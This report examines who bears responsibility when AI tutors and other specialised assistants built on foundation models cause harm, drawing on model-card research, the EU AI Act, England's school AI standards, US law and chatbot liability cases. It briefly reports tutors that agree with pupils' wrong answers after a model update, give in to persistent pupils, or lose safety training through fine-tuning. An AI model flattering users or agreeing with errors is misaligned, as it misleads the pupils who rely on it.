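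A school that doesn't use an AI tutor avoids the tutor's errors, false alarms and data collection. What pupils lose depends on what they would use instead. In the larger Eedi trial, pupils who used videos and practice questions scored as well on Star Maths as those with an AI tutor, and no expert had to check messages. In Sierra Leone, where the alternative was ordinary lessons, pupils without Gemini learned less. The case for leaving out the AI is therefore strongest in schools that already have good practice materials and teachers who use them.

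Pupils can use ChatGPT at home, so a school that rejects an AI tutor because it might weaken learning still has to decide which homework to set and how much of it to count towards grades.

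## Who is responsible when a specialised assistant causes harm?

Suppose an upstream developer updates its model, and a fractions tutor built on it starts accepting 2/5 as the answer to 1/2 + 1/3. The upstream developer doesn't know that twelve-year-olds use its model to learn fractions. The five-person company that built the tutor can't see the training that changed the model, and it didn't retest the tutor after the update. The school can't see the training or the system prompt, and no teacher reads the transcripts until half the class fails a test. All three could have reduced the harm, but each can fairly say that it lacked information another party had.

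### Where should the duty fall?

Only the upstream developer can retrain the model, and one fix can reach thousands of products. That is a good reason to require it to test for widespread faults such as sycophancy and to warn customers before changing the model. But it can't test for every classroom, and a reply about dating that suits an adult doesn't become a fault in the model when someone puts the model in a toy. If upstream developers were responsible for every use, they might simply forbid children's products in their terms. Google already forbids them, but PIRG still found toys described as running on Gemini.

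The downstream developer decides who the product is for, writes its instructions and earns money from selling it. It is also the first party that can test the finished tutor. However, a small company can't audit the training data, may not hear about an update to the foundation model, and may go bankrupt if ordered to pay large damages, leaving too little money to compensate the people harmed.

Schools and clinics see the users, so a school can notice that a class has picked up a false rule and stop using the tutor that afternoon. Yet few schools employ anyone who can evaluate a language model, and the educators Harvey and colleagues interviewed already resented the time they spent doing so. A duty to vet products may also favour whichever company supplies the most paperwork. The EDDS Institute, which audits educational software, told a UK parliamentary committee that schools adopt technology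 whose safety is "assumed, but not demonstrated". It wants independent audits of how products behave instead of checks on documents. The institute has an interest in more audits, but documents can't show whether a tutor gives in to a persistent pupil.

A sensible division of responsibility would give each party the work that only it can do. The upstream developer would disclose known faults and announce changes, the downstream developer would test the whole product, and the school would supervise its use and report problems. This depends on the parties sharing information, and they currently don't share much of it.

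### Usage policies and suspension

Most upstream developers have a usage policy that forbids certain uses of the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that when customers reach the model over the internet, the developer can enforce its restrictions and add safety filters. The developer can also cut off a customer without going to court, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear.

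Suspension works less well when the customer can switch to another provider. Kim's study of retired models showed that an application that uses only prompts takes little work to move to a replacement. A company that loses access on Friday could have its tutor running on a competitor's model by Monday, with the same poor safeguards. Suspension also cuts off pupils who were using the product safely, without fixing it.

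The upstream developer of a model that anyone can download cannot withdraw access to it. Seger and colleagues note that such a release is irreversible, and that the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. They were mainly worried about extreme risks such as biological weapons, so their case for restricting some releases has little bearing on fractions tutors, but their point about corrections does apply. A company that uses a downloaded model does avoid the silent updates that disrupted other products, because nobody can alter the model or switch it off remotely.

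### Do model cards give downstream developers what they need?

A model card is a document published with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that these cards do too little for the safety of products built on downloadable models. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in January 2026. Of these models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety information, but only 21.2% of the cards referred to a usage policy. The more popular models did not have more thorough cards.

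Chae and colleagues probably understate the problem because they searched for keywords. They count 256 cards as covering chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but their search terms for that category include any word starting with "capabilit", which would match a card that praises a model's translation capabilities.

They also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train one model on text or feedback from another, and a company that adopts the resulting model can't tell where its refusal behaviour came from. For UltraMedical, the medical model that did so badly on MedHarm, a reliable record of the exact model it was built from would have shown whether fine-tuning had erased Meta's safety training.

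A usage policy that forbids some uses of a model conflicts with a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use and modify the model. About 61% of the 500 models have permissive licences. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a company merely links to on a website. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it and most of the models carry the Apache licence.

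Chae and colleagues propose three linked documents:

- **A standard safety card.** It would name the starting model, any other models that shaped its training, the source of its safety training, and its known failures. It would also report how the model behaves when a user gradually escalates a request.
- **A standard usage policy.** Developers would stop writing their own incompatible lists of forbidden uses.
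- **A revised licence.** An adapted version of Apache 2.0 would include the usage policy, which would make the policy easier to enforce.

The card would also include an instruction for anyone who fine-tunes the model to test it again and replace the old safety information. This would help a company that trains a downloaded model on lesson transcripts. But the template has no entry for giving away answers or agreeing with a pupil's mistake, and it doesn't cover models that developers can use only through a company's service, such as those behind Khanmigo.

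Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively and that violations are hard to detect. They suggest outside audits and want hosting sites to remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. They leave open how to measure whether any of this reduces misuse.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products built on them. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to document them and inform downstream developers about them. As Chae and colleagues explain, most models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty. The exemption excludes open models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

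A company that modifies a general-purpose model can take on some of these duties itself. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a few thousand lesson transcripts might contain 5 million. Computing rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so one pass through the transcripts would use about a millionth of the threshold. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost, since a small set of medical conversations was enough to make one Llama model refuse far fewer harmful requests.

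The Act's strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Two versions of the fractions tutor would therefore come with quite different legal duties if only one of them did any of these things.

| | Tutor that only explains | Tutor that grades or places pupils |
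|---|---|---|
| Likely category | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Developer's main duties | Make clear that the pupil is dealing with an AI | Also manage risks, check any training data, keep documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and register the system |
| School's main duties | Help staff understand AI | Also follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and tell pupils that it uses the system |
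| When they apply | Now | The additional duties start on 2 December 2027 |

Many real tutors fall between the two. The Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when a system uses the results only to steer a pupil's learning. A tutor that decides a pupil hasn't mastered common denominators and assigns a week of revision could therefore be high-risk, even though it gives no grade. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow preparatory task. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a running record of a child's mistakes may well count as profiling.

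A school can also move a tutor into the high-risk category by using it to assign marks when it was built to explain material. The school may then legally become the system's "provider" and take on the developer's duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the original developer must then share documentation, disclose known failures and give the school technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the school responsible for the developer's duties without access to this information.

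Under a separate rule, the company that supplies the model inside a high-risk product must agree in writing with the product's developer on the information, access and help it will provide. The rule applies to suppliers of general-purpose models even if they release the model under an open-source licence. It is hard to see how this will work for a model that thousands of strangers download. The amendments add fines for breaking either rule.

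They also delay the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in education (see the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices.

A grading tool already on sale before December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If its maker intended it for public authorities, which may include state schools, it must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendments don't settle whether putting a new foundation model in an existing tutor counts as a significant change. If it does, an update by the model's developer could make a company subject to the full set of duties even though the company changed nothing itself.

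Which regulator supervises a specialised assistant in the EU depends partly on who made the underlying model. The EU's AI Office generally supervises a product built by the same corporate group as its model, such as Google's Guided Learning mode. National authorities supervise a tutor that a small company builds on Gemini. If a fault in Gemini affected both products, the AI Office and national authorities might both have to investigate it.

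### England's standards for AI in schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, is much more specific about teaching than the AI Act. It expects a tutor to:

- start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt;
- report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do their thinking;
- avoid flattery, unjustified confidence and any suggestion that it has feelings;
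- keep its filters working throughout a conversation, and limit how long pupils use it;
- look for signs of distress, direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead when needed.

The company must also confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before it activates the product, so that alerts reach that person.

These standards address many of the harms that researchers have found in tutors. The rule on answers may be too rigid, because by default it also rules out complete worked examples, even for pupils who are new to a method. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge. The duty to monitor pupils' emotional engagement is also hard to reconcile with the duty to store as little personal data as possible.

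A company that sells tutors in both England and the EU has to be careful about how they detect distress. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotion recognition from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a tutor can check typed messages for signs of distress. A tutor that analyses a child's voice for those signs would have to rely on the safety exception.

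The Department for Education recognises that only companies further up the supply chain can meet some of its standards. It still makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that those companies do. This gives the school one company to hold to account, but that company has to vouch for a model it can't inspect. The supplier must also test new models before release, which is impossible if the upstream developer changes the model without telling anyone.

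The standards are guidance, so a school can still buy a tutor that fails them. The UK government does require every product in its AI tutoring programme to meet them, but it was slower to write standards into law. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that ministers rejected amendments to a schools bill and would only "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, supported enforceable standards.

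On 10 November 2026, the government went further and set out plans that would require educational technology, including AI tutors, to meet safety standards (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education will run a certification scheme itself and may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join.

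### Which US laws bind these products?

In the United States, AI tutors and similar products come under a mixture of privacy, chatbot and medical-device laws. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts how schools that receive federal education money disclose pupils' records. A school can share records with a tutoring company without asking parents if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do, handles the data under the school's direct control, and uses the records only for that work. The school is mainly responsible for complying, and families can't sue under FERPA.

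The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies directly to companies that collect personal information online from children under 13. They generally need a parent's consent, though federal guidance has let schools give it for purely educational uses. When the Federal Trade Commission revised the COPPA rule in 2025, it stated that a company needs separate consent to disclose a child's data to others for training AI. A tutoring company therefore has to know what the developer of its foundation model does with pupils' messages. California and many other states also prohibit school technology companies from selling pupils' data or using it for targeted advertising.

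None of these privacy laws requires the tutor to teach well. Newer state laws deal with what chatbots say. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A talking toy with a memory could well qualify as a companion chatbot. A plain fractions tutor probably wouldn't, but one with a name, a personality and memories of earlier chats is harder to classify. New York has a similar law.

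Other states regulate therapy by chatbot. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental-health care, and bars public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's mental-health work. An AI tutor that alerts a counsellor about self-harm carries less legal risk there than one that tries to counsel the child.

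Utah's HB 452 gives the maker of a mental-health chatbot a possible legal defence if, among other things, it documents the foundation models and training data it used. A company that rents a model can name it, but usually can't describe its training data in any detail. A company that trains its own model can therefore use the defence more easily.

At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. It usually doesn't regulate software that only promotes general wellness. Two apps could run on the same model and give the same replies, yet only the one sold as a treatment for depression would need the agency's approval. When FDA advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI product for that use.

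### Who pays for the harm?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake went against the deployer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, as stated on the page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

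In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. A tribunal in British Columbia said this suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

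The decision in *Moffatt* doesn't identify the chatbot's technology, although it is often cited as a case about generative AI. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may well have used scripted answers. The reasoning would apply to both scripted and generative chatbots. However, decisions of this small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever had built the chatbot.

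A Florida lawsuit sought to hold an upstream developer liable. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, arguing that it had supplied technology for the app and helped to integrate it. Google said that it had not created or managed the app. In May 2025, a federal judge let the case continue, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

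At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Google's links with Character Technologies were unusually close, since the app's founders had worked on chatbots at Google and later returned there. An upstream developer that only sells a five-person company access to its model has a better argument that it took no part in designing the tutor.

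In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued the supplier of screening software instead of the employers who had used it. A federal court in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, and in May 2025 it let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age-discrimination claim together. Workday resembles a downstream developer more than the maker of a foundation model. The case suggests that a company selling software for grading or placing pupils could be sued, not just the school that uses it.

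European law will soon give injured people a clearer way to seek compensation from upstream developers. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must have new product liability rules in place for products sold after that date. The rules treat software as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A foundation model inside a health assistant could count as a component. An injured patient could then claim from the model's developer, even if the small company that built the assistant had no money. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, which may be difficult if a poor system prompt contributed to the harm.

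These rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not the harm to a pupil who learns less. American courts have also generally refused to hear claims for bad teaching. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a California court rejected a claim from a young man who said he had finished high school reading at the level of a ten-year-old. The judges saw no workable standard of care for teaching and too many other possible causes of failure.

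A pupil whose AI tutor gave away every answer would probably face the same obstacles. A school that wants compensation for lost learning would have a better chance if its contract provided for it, for example by tying part of the payment to pupils' results in an unassisted test.
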